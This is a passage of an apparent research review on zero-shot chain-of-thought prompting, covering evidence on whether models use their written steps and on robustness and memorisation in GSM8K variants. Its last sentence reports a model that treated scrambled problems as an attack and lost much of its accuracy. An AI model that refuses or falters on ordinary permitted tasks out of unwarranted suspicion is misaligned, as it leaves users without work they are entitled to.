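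On many models and datasets, a plan alone did not account for most of the gain. Accuracy rose much more when the model also worked through the plan in writing, and was usually highest when a computer ran the plan as a program. Sprague and colleagues conclude that the written steps help mainly with doing calculations and tracking the results. For arithmetic word problems, this is good evidence that the content of the steps matters, though it comes from few-shot prompts.

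Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) emphasized form more in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*. They gave Llama and Gemma models four worked examples and measured how closely the output followed a template in which the model takes quantities from the question, applies an operation, states the result and ends with a phrase like "the answer is". They tested the models on GSM8K, using examples written for it and examples borrowed from other tasks. Prompts that led to closer adherence to the template also led to higher accuracy, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92 for the five models reported.

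The data can't support Yang, Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the structure of the steps matters more than their logical correctness. Each correlation seems to rest on fewer than eight prompts, since 0.75 was not statistically significant and would have been with eight or more. More importantly, the template includes an operation and its result, so an output that follows it contains some arithmetic. The examples from a sports task probably led to lower scores because they contain no sums to imitate, which would fit an explanation based on calculation equally well.

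The position paper *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that a chain of thought is only a constrained imitation of reasoning patterns seen in training. Imitation could well explain why a model writes steps when prompted, but the model may still use their content. The mistakes that Lanham and colleagues inserted into the steps are a better test of whether it does. Replacing 24% with 20% in a sentence leaves its form unchanged, so the answer would stay the same if only the form mattered. On AQuA-RAT, the answer changed in roughly half the cases.

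## Testing whether the ability was there before the prompt

Altering a chain of thought shows whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the model could already write good steps before the prompt included a trigger sentence. Kojima and colleagues argued that large models pick up a general ability to solve problems in several steps, and that the trigger sentence draws it out.

### The training-data objection

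OpenAI may have trained text-davinci-002 on worked solutions, but it did not publish the training data, so outsiders could not check. If the data included such solutions, the prompt may only have triggered behavior the model had already learned from them.

Kojima and colleagues listed the lack of public information about the models' training data as a limitation, but they noted that "Let's think step by step" also helped the original GPT-3 and PaLM, which had no instruction training, and that it helped on tasks other than arithmetic. They added that OpenAI's account of how it trained models to follow instructions describes nothing aimed at multi-step reasoning.

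The results on other tasks are good evidence against memorised answers. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names that the researchers drew at random, so its training text is unlikely to have contained the answers. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 57.6% with the prompt. But these results can't rule out that the model learned to write out steps from maths solutions and then did the same on other tasks.

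OpenAI's account is less helpful. OpenAI used data up to October 2019 to further train text-davinci-001 and data up to June 2021 to train text-davinci-002, so a description of one model may not fit the other.

Models can gain from the prompt without instruction training, though sometimes by less. On MultiArith, adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for the original GPT-3 and 41 for PaLM 540B, neither of which had instruction training, compared with 61 for text-davinci-002, which had. On GSM8K, PaLM gained as much as text-davinci-002. In the GPT-3 family, about three quarters of the MultiArith gain appeared only after instruction training. PaLM and GPT-3 also learned from web text, which contains many worked solutions.

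A model that learned to solve problems from worked solutions still had the ability before the prompt, so the objection does not refute the narrow claim. It does affect how far the result applies to other models. If the ability comes from ordinary text, any large model should have it, but if it comes from special training, a model without that training may not.

### Trying other first tokens

Greedy decoding follows only the likeliest first token. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked at what a model writes after less likely ones. Their prompt contains the question in the plain "Q:" and "A:" layout, with no trigger sentence and no examples. The method has four steps:

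1. Take the ten tokens that the model rates likeliest to come first in the answer.
2. Continue from each one with greedy decoding, which gives ten replies.
3. Find the final answer in each reply and measure the model's confidence in it.
4. Keep the reply with the highest confidence.

To measure confidence, they take each token of the final answer and subtract the probability of the second-likeliest token from the probability of the likeliest. They then average over the n tokens of the answer:

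Δ = (1/n) Σ (p₁ − p₂)

A value near 1 means the model was almost certain of every token in the answer, while a value near 0 means another token was about as likely.

In one GSM8K problem, Kylar wants to buy 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. The correct total is $64, for eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3. PaLM-2 Large (PaLM 2-L in the OPRO search) answered $60 under greedy decoding, with a confidence of 0.029. Several other first tokens led straight to $60, with confidence between 0.03 and 0.06. The tenth most likely first token began a worked solution, which subtracted a 40% discount on eight glasses ($16) from the full price of $80 and reached $64 with a confidence of 0.994.

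A majority vote would have failed here because most of the replies shown gave the wrong answer. The confidence measure picked the correct reply without an answer key.

Wang and Zhou compared the method with ordinary decoding on GSM8K, using models without instruction training.

| Method | Replies per problem | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Vote over random samples | 10 | 12.9% | 40.6% |
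| Most confident of ten first tokens | 10 | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Trigger sentence, greedy decoding | 1 | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Trigger sentence, vote over random samples | 10 | 39.4% | 85.3% |

Random sampling helped little without the trigger because the models nearly always started with a direct answer. Branching makes the model begin its reply in ten different ways, and some of these lead it to show its working. Wang and Zhou read the most confident reply to each of the first 100 GSM8K problems, and 88 contained a chain of thought.

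These results are strong evidence that the models could write useful steps without being told to. The steps were among the model's likely continuations, but greedy decoding did not select them. The results also help show how well hidden the ability was, which the 2022 results left open. This varied between problems, even for the same model. For Kylar's glasses, the steps began with a token ten places down the list. In another of Wang and Zhou's examples, a farmer has 16 eggs, uses 7 and sells the rest at $2 each, and the greedy reply already contained the working.

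The trigger sentence still helped PaLM-2 Large more than branching did, and it needed only one reply. Part of that lead may come from the token cap, which was 128 for the branching runs and 256 for the trigger runs. With ten replies each, the trigger was well ahead on both models. Replies to the trigger normally start with working, so a vote has ten worked solutions to choose from.

Branching has limits too. On made-up arithmetic expressions, it raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 39% to 56% on the easiest set, but from 0% to only 16% on the hardest. The ten replies usually included correct working when a problem took one or two steps, but rarely when it took three or more. The model also tended to calculate from left to right, ignoring the order of operations. Wang and Zhou conclude that worked examples can teach a method on artificial tasks like these. A gain from such examples is therefore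 poor evidence that the ability was already there. The trigger sentence supplies no method, so a gain from it is better evidence.

### Strengthening one feature at the first token

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) triggered step-by-step reasoning by intervening on the models' internal features. They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training problems under two prompts. The baseline prompt explicitly asked for the answer without explanation. The other combined the trigger sentence with a short plan for solving the problem.

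Researchers recorded one layer's activations, the numbers it passes on, at the first token of each reply. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites those numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept the features whose average strength differed most between the two prompts, strengthened them one at a time, and selected those that raised accuracy on the training problems.

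The researchers prompted the models for a direct answer and strengthened the selected features only at the first token of the reply. They used one feature for each Llama model, five for each Qwen model and ten for each Gemma model. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set, with the average reply length in tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, strengthened | Step-by-step prompt |
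|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

Strengthening randomly chosen features does not have this effect. When He and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged 26.1% over ten runs, close to the unmodified model's 24.5%.

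He and colleagues describe reasoning as a latent internal mechanism that a prompt can switch on. The feature made Llama-3.1-8B start writing out its working. Its replies grew from 17 tokens to 83, enough for a short worked solution, whereas silent computation would have raised accuracy while replies stayed at about 17 tokens. The tests with filler text suggest that the written steps then produced most of the gain in accuracy.

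The first token of the reply supports the same conclusion. Without strengthening the feature, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first tokens on one GSM8K problem were a dollar sign and numbers such as 16 and 12. With the feature strengthened, the most likely was "Let", which is also the first word of the trigger sentence. Strengthening the feature may therefore work much like Wang and Zhou's branching, by steering the model away from a direct answer at the first token. He and colleagues did not report what happens when the evaluator starts the reply with "Let", which would be an easy test of whether strengthening the feature does anything more.

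The timing fits this reading. In Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening only the best feature had much less effect at the second token or later than at the first. By the second token, the model has often begun to state an answer.

### Does the feature track reasoning or its look?

He and colleagues also tested whether the feature responds to stock phrases. They told Llama-3.1-8B to restate the problem using words such as "First", "Next" and "Therefore", without doing any calculations, and then give the answer. This prompt activated the feature less than the direct prompt did. Prompts such as "Explain how you get the answer" activated it strongly, although they don't mention steps. This is good evidence that the feature does not simply detect the layout of a step-by-step solution.

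Across 200 GSM8K problems answered with the step-by-step prompt, the feature was about as active before wrong answers as before right ones, so it doesn't detect good reasoning either. He et al. interpret it as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode.

The correlation between the type of prompt and the feature's activity was only 0.14. Under the step-by-step prompt, the feature's average activity was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.41, which suggests that it stayed near zero on most problems. So strengthening this feature can start step-by-step working, but the prompt probably starts it mainly in other ways.

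He and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, giving Qwen3-4B the step-by-step prompt and suppressing 25 of the selected features throughout the prompt and the reply. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the average reply grew from 421 tokens to 479. They take this as evidence that the features contribute to correct reasoning and that long replies alone are not enough.

If suppression only took away the benefit of written working, accuracy should have dropped to about 34.5%, the direct-answer score. It dropped far below that, so suppression may also have damaged the model's general ability to do arithmetic or understand the question.

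The token cap may also have affected the results. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Qwen3-4B's replies averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12, so nearly all of them probably hit a cap just above that length. If the same cap applied on GSM8K, many of the suppressed replies probably stopped before reaching an answer. The 61.1% would then also be too low, and the apparent near-tie between the prompt and the strengthened features on this model would be unreliable.

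GPQA was the natural check for general damage from suppression, because step-by-step prompting did not help there. Suppression left accuracy almost unchanged, at 21.7% against 18.8%. But both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Accuracy had almost no room to fall, so the result can't show whether suppression harmed the model.

A better control would use a task that the model does well without written working, such as one-step sums, and check whether its accuracy stays high under suppression. Suppressing 25 other features of similar strength would be another useful control. He and colleagues ran a random control for strengthening but reported none for suppression.

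### Models without instruction training

All six models in He and colleagues' main experiment had instruction training. The results show that these models had the ability before the prompt, but can't show that their base models had it.

Wang, Ma and Xu (2025), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, tried something similar on base models. They trained a classifier to detect from a model's activations whether the model was writing a chain of thought. While the model wrote, they adjusted its activations in small steps until the classifier's score was high, with a penalty for moving too far from the original values.

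The gains were small. Mistral-7B rose from 11.3% to 18.2% on GSM8K and from 15.6% to 23.3% on MultiArith. Branching on the first token had raised the same model to 25.1% and 45.7%, from slightly lower baselines. The model evidently had more ability than the adjustments drew out. Each method gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, so a small gain from one method is weak evidence that the model had little ability.

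In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a reasoning model's skill its base model already has. They compared reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for reaching correct answers in its own attempts, with distillation, in which the developer trains it to imitate solutions written by another model, here DeepSeek-R1.

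The researchers built a hybrid from each pair of base and reasoning models. The base model writes the reply while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations indicate which kind of step comes next, such as checking a result or backtracking to try another approach. The researchers then shift the base model's activations in a direction that produces that kind of step. Each hybrid uses only 5 to 15 such directions.

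The table shows GSM8K accuracy for six of the nine pairs. The last column gives the share of the gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closed.

| Base model | Reasoning model's training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 51.9% | 68.1% | 74.7% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 71.5% | 90.7% | 93.4% | 88% |
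| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 45.6% | 44.0% | 94.3% | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 77.3% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |

Across GSM8K and two sets of harder maths problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for models trained by distillation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

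The reinforcement-learning half of this argument is convincing for word problems. The researchers steered the 7-billion-parameter model on only 7% of its GSM8K tokens, which gave them little opportunity to supply the answers. Replacing the learned directions with random ones made two of the hybrids worse than their base models.

But the hybrid depended on the reasoning model, which chose every moment to step in, and the researchers had fitted the directions to that model's output. The result shows that the base model could carry out the steps when the reasoning model chose the timing, not that one sentence at the start would be enough. The larger base models also solved most GSM8K problems unaided, so the test mainly concerns the problems they still got wrong.

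The distillation result is less certain. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may have failed to capture what the distilled models do, in which case the 11% figure may underestimate the base models' ability.

### Editing the training data

Researchers can test the training-data objection directly if they can change the data and retrain the model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* with Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions.

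The first experiment tested different openings to find ones that make the base model reason. Starting the reply with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, while a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. The longer replies that followed "Okay" don't explain the gain, because some other openings led to replies twice as long and scored below 42%.

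"Okay" contains no more instruction than "First,", which did nearly as well as the best trigger sentence in 2022. Its effect probably comes from a late stage of Olmo's base training, where 83% of the synthetic worked solutions begin with "Okay". Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that stage's data and repeated the training on a tenth of the usual amount. With "Chicken" as the opening, the model trained on unedited data scored 2.4% on MATH-500. The model trained on edited data scored 37.2%, about the same as it did with "Okay" (38.3%).

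They then also replaced "step by step", the phrase in the trigger sentence, with "duck duck goose" in the training data. This time, they put the instruction in the prompt and let the model start the reply itself.

| Instruction in the prompt | Original data | Edited data |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 12% | 15% |
| Think duck duck goose | 6% | 17% |

After the edit, a meaningless phrase worked as well as the real one. The real phrase still worked even though the edit had removed it from this stage of training, probably because the model had already learned it from earlier text. "Okay" also still worked after it was removed, and the researchers found that it had helped before this stage began. It stopped working only when they taught the model to use "Okay" as the label that introduces a question. The model then responded to that opening by writing new questions, and its accuracy fell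 to 0.2%.

These experiments separate the model's ability to solve the problems from the phrase that prompts it to do so. Renaming a word changed which word led to a correct solution without teaching the model any mathematics. The objection is therefore partly right, because a phrase works through what followed it in training, and Olmo's training included worked solutions written for training. The narrow claim of Kojima and colleagues also holds, because the model could solve the problems whichever phrase prompted the working.

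Neither result necessarily holds for other models. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found no effective opening for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid closed none of the gap for the same model. Strengthening one feature in the instruction-trained version raised its score by 49 points. Llama's base training may have included fewer worked solutions, or the researchers may not have found the right opening.

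To test this on a particular open model, a researcher can give its base version the bare question and begin the reply with each of ten or twenty different openings. They can then count how many openings lead to written working, and record accuracy and reply length for each. As with trigger sentences, the final score should come from separate problems. If several ordinary openings lead to correct working, the ability was there before the prompt, but if only worked examples do, the examples may have taught it.

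## Testing whether accuracy survives changed problems

A model may also solve a word problem because its training data included that problem or a very similar one. GSM8K and its worked solutions have been public since 2021, so a model could have memorized the steps for the problem about James's plane, and the trigger sentence would then only prompt it to repeat them. Reading the chain of thought can't show whether this happened, because a memorized solution looks the same as one the model worked out.

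Researchers test whether a model is recalling answers by changing a problem but keeping the method needed to solve it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to a GSM8K problem about two people's ages in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. The table shows their version beside the original and a version with new numbers.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
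|---|---|---|
| Original | Jessica is 6 years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. How old is Jessica now? | 24 |
| New numbers | Jessica is 9 years older than Claire, who will be 31 in four years. How old is Jessica now? | 36 |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original, plus: 20 years ago, Claire's father was 3 times as old as Jessica. | 24 |

A model that had memorised the original might answer 24 to the version with new numbers. The irrelevant sentence tests whether the model relies on a pattern common to word problems, which seldom contain a number the solver doesn't need. A model that has learned this pattern may try to use the father's age in its calculation. Patel and colleagues made similar changes to create SVAMP, on which the trigger phrase improved accuracy only slightly in 2022.

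Most of these tests put worked examples in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about the zero-shot method. For strong chat models, the results probably carry over to zero-shot prompting, because examples now make little difference to those models.

### Reruns on current models

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), the best-known test of this kind, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Another version added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

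GPT-4o scored 94.9% on problems generated from templates and 63.1% when irrelevant clauses were added. Mirzadeh and colleagues took results like this as a sign that language models match patterns rather than reason logically.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, again with eight worked examples. The original problems with added clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Accuracy on these problems fell about as far as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the new clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from no drop.

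In one rejected clause, a later review counted three of Qasim's baskets as two-pointers, which could well change his total. In one that passed, Luis took 3 unpaid days off in February, but the question is about a later month.

Ambiguity probably explains much of the 2024 drop, but the rerun can't show that it explains all of it. With 117 problems and accuracy near 95%, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so a real drop of 3 or 4 points could go unnoticed. The choice of judge is a bigger weakness. A language model is likely to call a clause relevant if that clause misleads other language models, so the filter may have removed genuine mistakes along with the ambiguous problems. A second judge, Claude Opus, passed 36% of the clauses and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero, but it is a language model too. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) proposes a better check, giving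 human solvers the problems that models keep failing.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tests whether misleading clauses lower accuracy because of their meaning or because they add a number. The study paired each misleading clause with a filler clause that contained the same number but suggested no calculation. The filler lowered accuracy by 6.7 points for direct answers and 5.2 with a chain of thought, while the misleading clauses lowered it by about 10 points either way. Filler without digits had no measurable effect. The extra numbers therefore account for half or more of the drop. Because the misleading clauses lowered accuracy about equally with and without a chain of thought, its benefit stayed roughly the same.

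Smaller models still have trouble with changed problems. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 GSM8K problems in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity, and ran 4,473 tests on each of four models. A model "collapsed" at a level if its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unchanged problems. The stronger models coped with rewording, typos and altered layout. GPT-4o mini collapsed on added context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled easily. All four models, including the reasoning model o4-mini, did badly on questions with an impossible premise, computing an answer when they should have objected. They seem to have learned to treat every word problem as solvable.

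The drops are also larger outside English. In *DAGGER* (2026), which uses word problems in Bangla, distracting sentences cut the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompted with five worked examples, from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points. MGSM-Pro, a test described by Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, has five variants per problem in nine languages. Changing the digits caused large drops in many of the languages with little training text. This could happen because models process these languages poorly, or because they recognise a famous English problem in translation and recall its answer.

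### Whether new numbers lower the score at all

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models with prompts that each contained eight worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step". The table shows a few of their results, which are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses that matter | One clause that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
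| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The column for problems with two added clauses measures difficulty more than recall. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The longer version adds a third rate and a discount, which bring the cost down to $18. A model with a small chance of error at each step will get more of the longer problems wrong because they take more steps, even if it understands them perfectly.

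The column for new names and numbers is the one that tests recall, and it shows no drop for GPT-4o. For the weaker models, the dispute has been over whether the drops are noise. Each original score is based on only 100 problems, so a score of 87% has a standard error of over 3 points. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested the models one at a time and found that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better.

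Two of those four results may be errors in the published table. It gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-trained version the same score on the changed problems, 25.6%, and gives both versions of Llama3-8b 74.6%. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the base models, Gemma-7b went from 48.0% to 47.7% and Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

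Długosz and colleagues ran 20 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, using the original prompt. They modelled the difficulty of each template separately, because 50 variants of one problem are not independent. Eight models did significantly worse on the new versions when considered individually, but only Phi-2's drop remained significant after a correction for testing 20 models at once.

Yet 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, by about 5 points on average, which suggests that the drop was not just chance. The new versions contain larger numbers, which may explain the drop without any loss of memorised answers. Once the researchers allowed for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The ICLR Blogposts analysis found one template that can't produce the original problem, because its total starts at 100 toys and the original has 62.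 For Phi-3.5-mini, the larger sums in that template would lower accuracy by an estimated 4.5 points, while its whole drop in the 2024 test was 5.9 points.

Phi-2's accuracy fell by 20 points on the changed problems with the original prompt and by 17 with a more structured one. When the model wrote a Python program and a computer did the arithmetic, its score on the changed problems was no longer significantly lower than on the originals. The model could still set up the changed problems, so the earlier drops probably came from arithmetic errors rather than memorisation of the originals.

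Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that these statistics treat each answer as a matter of chance, whereas someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever names it uses. They found that Gemma2-9b sometimes solved an original problem but failed it when only the names changed, which harder arithmetic cannot explain. They also accepted that the drops in accuracy would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. The point about names is fair, but it shows that the model is unreliable, not that it memorized the problem. A model that had memorized the problem might fail when the names change, but so might one that works out the answer correctly nine times in ten.

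### Freshly written problems

If only the numbers in a problem change, a model could still follow a memorised solution and swap in the new values. Entirely new problems avoid this. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. They kept it private so that it would not leak into training data. The prompts contained five worked examples.

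Their main difficulty was to make the new problems as hard as the old ones. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from the new set.
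- Two models whose training data predates GSM8K scored about the same on both.

The largest drops in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k were 8 points, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k. GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so recall accounted for some of its GSM8K score but not most of it.

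Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems, since a model tends to assign higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned the text higher probability tended to lose more accuracy, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36. The Llemma models lost almost no accuracy, although their public training data contained a few GSM8K problems. One Mistral variant lost a lot of accuracy even though it assigned the test text a fairly low probability. It may have learned the solutions indirectly, through a second model that scored its steps during training. Test problems in the training data are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an inflated score.

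### Irrelevant sentences and the zero-shot prompt

Shi and colleagues ran the only one of these tests with results for the 2022 trigger sentence without examples. They made many versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems by adding one irrelevant sentence, then sampled 4,000 of these versions to form a set called GSM-IC. The table shows the accuracy of code-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3 family.

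| Prompt | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger sentence | 44.0% | 29.0% |
| Trigger sentence, vote over 20 samples | 76.0% | 64.3% |
| One worked example | 95.0% | 72.4% |
| One worked example, vote over 20 samples | 96.0% | 88.1% |

Adding an irrelevant sentence to the problems cut the model's accuracy by a third with the trigger phrase and by a quarter with one worked example. Only one of the 100 problems was answered correctly whichever irrelevant sentence was added. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the trigger and 5.4 points with the worked example.

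The model often used the irrelevant number in its calculation, but not always. In one problem, Maria buys a bar of soap for $8 every two months, so a year's supply costs $48. When the problem also included a sentence about a neighbor who buys shampoo every 10 months, the model multiplied 8 by 12 and answered $96. It did not use the 10, but it left out the fact that each bar lasts two months. Irrelevant sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy more than unrelated ones. For the prompt with one worked example, accuracy was 63.1% with same-topic sentences and 80.7% with unrelated ones.

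These drops are probably somewhat too large, because Shi and colleagues chose only problems that at least one of their prompts had solved. That selection favours lucky successes, some of which any change to the text would undo. The study also collected no direct answers, so its results show that accuracy with the trigger fell, but not whether the trigger's gain over direct answers shrank.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, confirmed the weakness on synthetic problems where they controlled every distracting fact. These facts affected both the steps the models chose and their arithmetic. Training on strong distractors helped, so a model's resistance to distraction depends partly on its training data.

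### Building a check for one's own evaluation

It is better to use many problems with a few variants each than the reverse. Suppose a tester compares each of T original problems with V variants of it. Let p be the model's accuracy and ρ the correlation between its results on two variants of the same problem. The difficulty that an original shares with its variants cancels out in the comparison. What remains is the noise in one original answer and in the average of V variant answers, so the standard error of the drop is roughly

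√(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)(1 + 1/V)/T)

With accuracy p at 90%, a correlation ρ of 0.5 between variants of the same problem, and 100 problems, the standard error is 3.0 points for one variant per problem, 2.3 for five and 2.1 for fifty. With 500 problems and five variants of each, it is 1.0 point, small enough to detect a drop of about 2 points. The tester can estimate ρ from a trial run. To calculate a confidence interval from the final data, the tester should resample whole problems with all their variants, as Długosz and colleagues did.

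Keeping the difficulty equal takes more work than generating the variants. The new numbers should have as many digits as the old ones, the ranges should include the original values, and the answers should be whole if the original's was. Someone who hasn't seen the answer key should solve a sample. Of the 2,108 problems written for GSM1k, a third failed this step because the second person got a different answer. If a variant adds a clause, it should be compared with one that adds a matched filler clause with the same number, and a person should check whether the added clause changes the question. The variants should be new and unpublished, because GSM-Symbolic has been public since 2024.

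The tester should run the model with and without the trigger sentence on both the original and the changed problems, because memorisation can distort the gain measured on the originals. Memorised final answers raise the direct-answer baseline and make the gain look too small, while memorised worked solutions raise the chain-of-thought score and make it look too large.

| Result on the variants | Likely cause |
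|---|---|
| The model gives the original problem's answer | Recall of the answer |
| Only direct-answer accuracy falls | Memorised answers had raised the baseline |
| Chain-of-thought accuracy falls on numbers of the same size, even when a program does the arithmetic | Recall of the solution |
| Accuracy recovers when a program does the arithmetic | Harder sums |
| Accuracy falls only when a clause is added | Distraction or ambiguity |

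Wrong answers that match the original problem's answer are the most specific sign of recall, and counting them takes almost no extra work. Answers that are small numbers will sometimes match by chance, so the tester should compare the count with how often the model gives the answer to some other problem.

Reading the wrong replies can also help show whether a drop in accuracy comes from reliance on recall or from something else. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the text of competition problems in 13 ways, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% of its accuracy on average, while the accuracy of most leading models held up. The paper attributes the loss to safety training that led the model to treat scrambled text as an attack.
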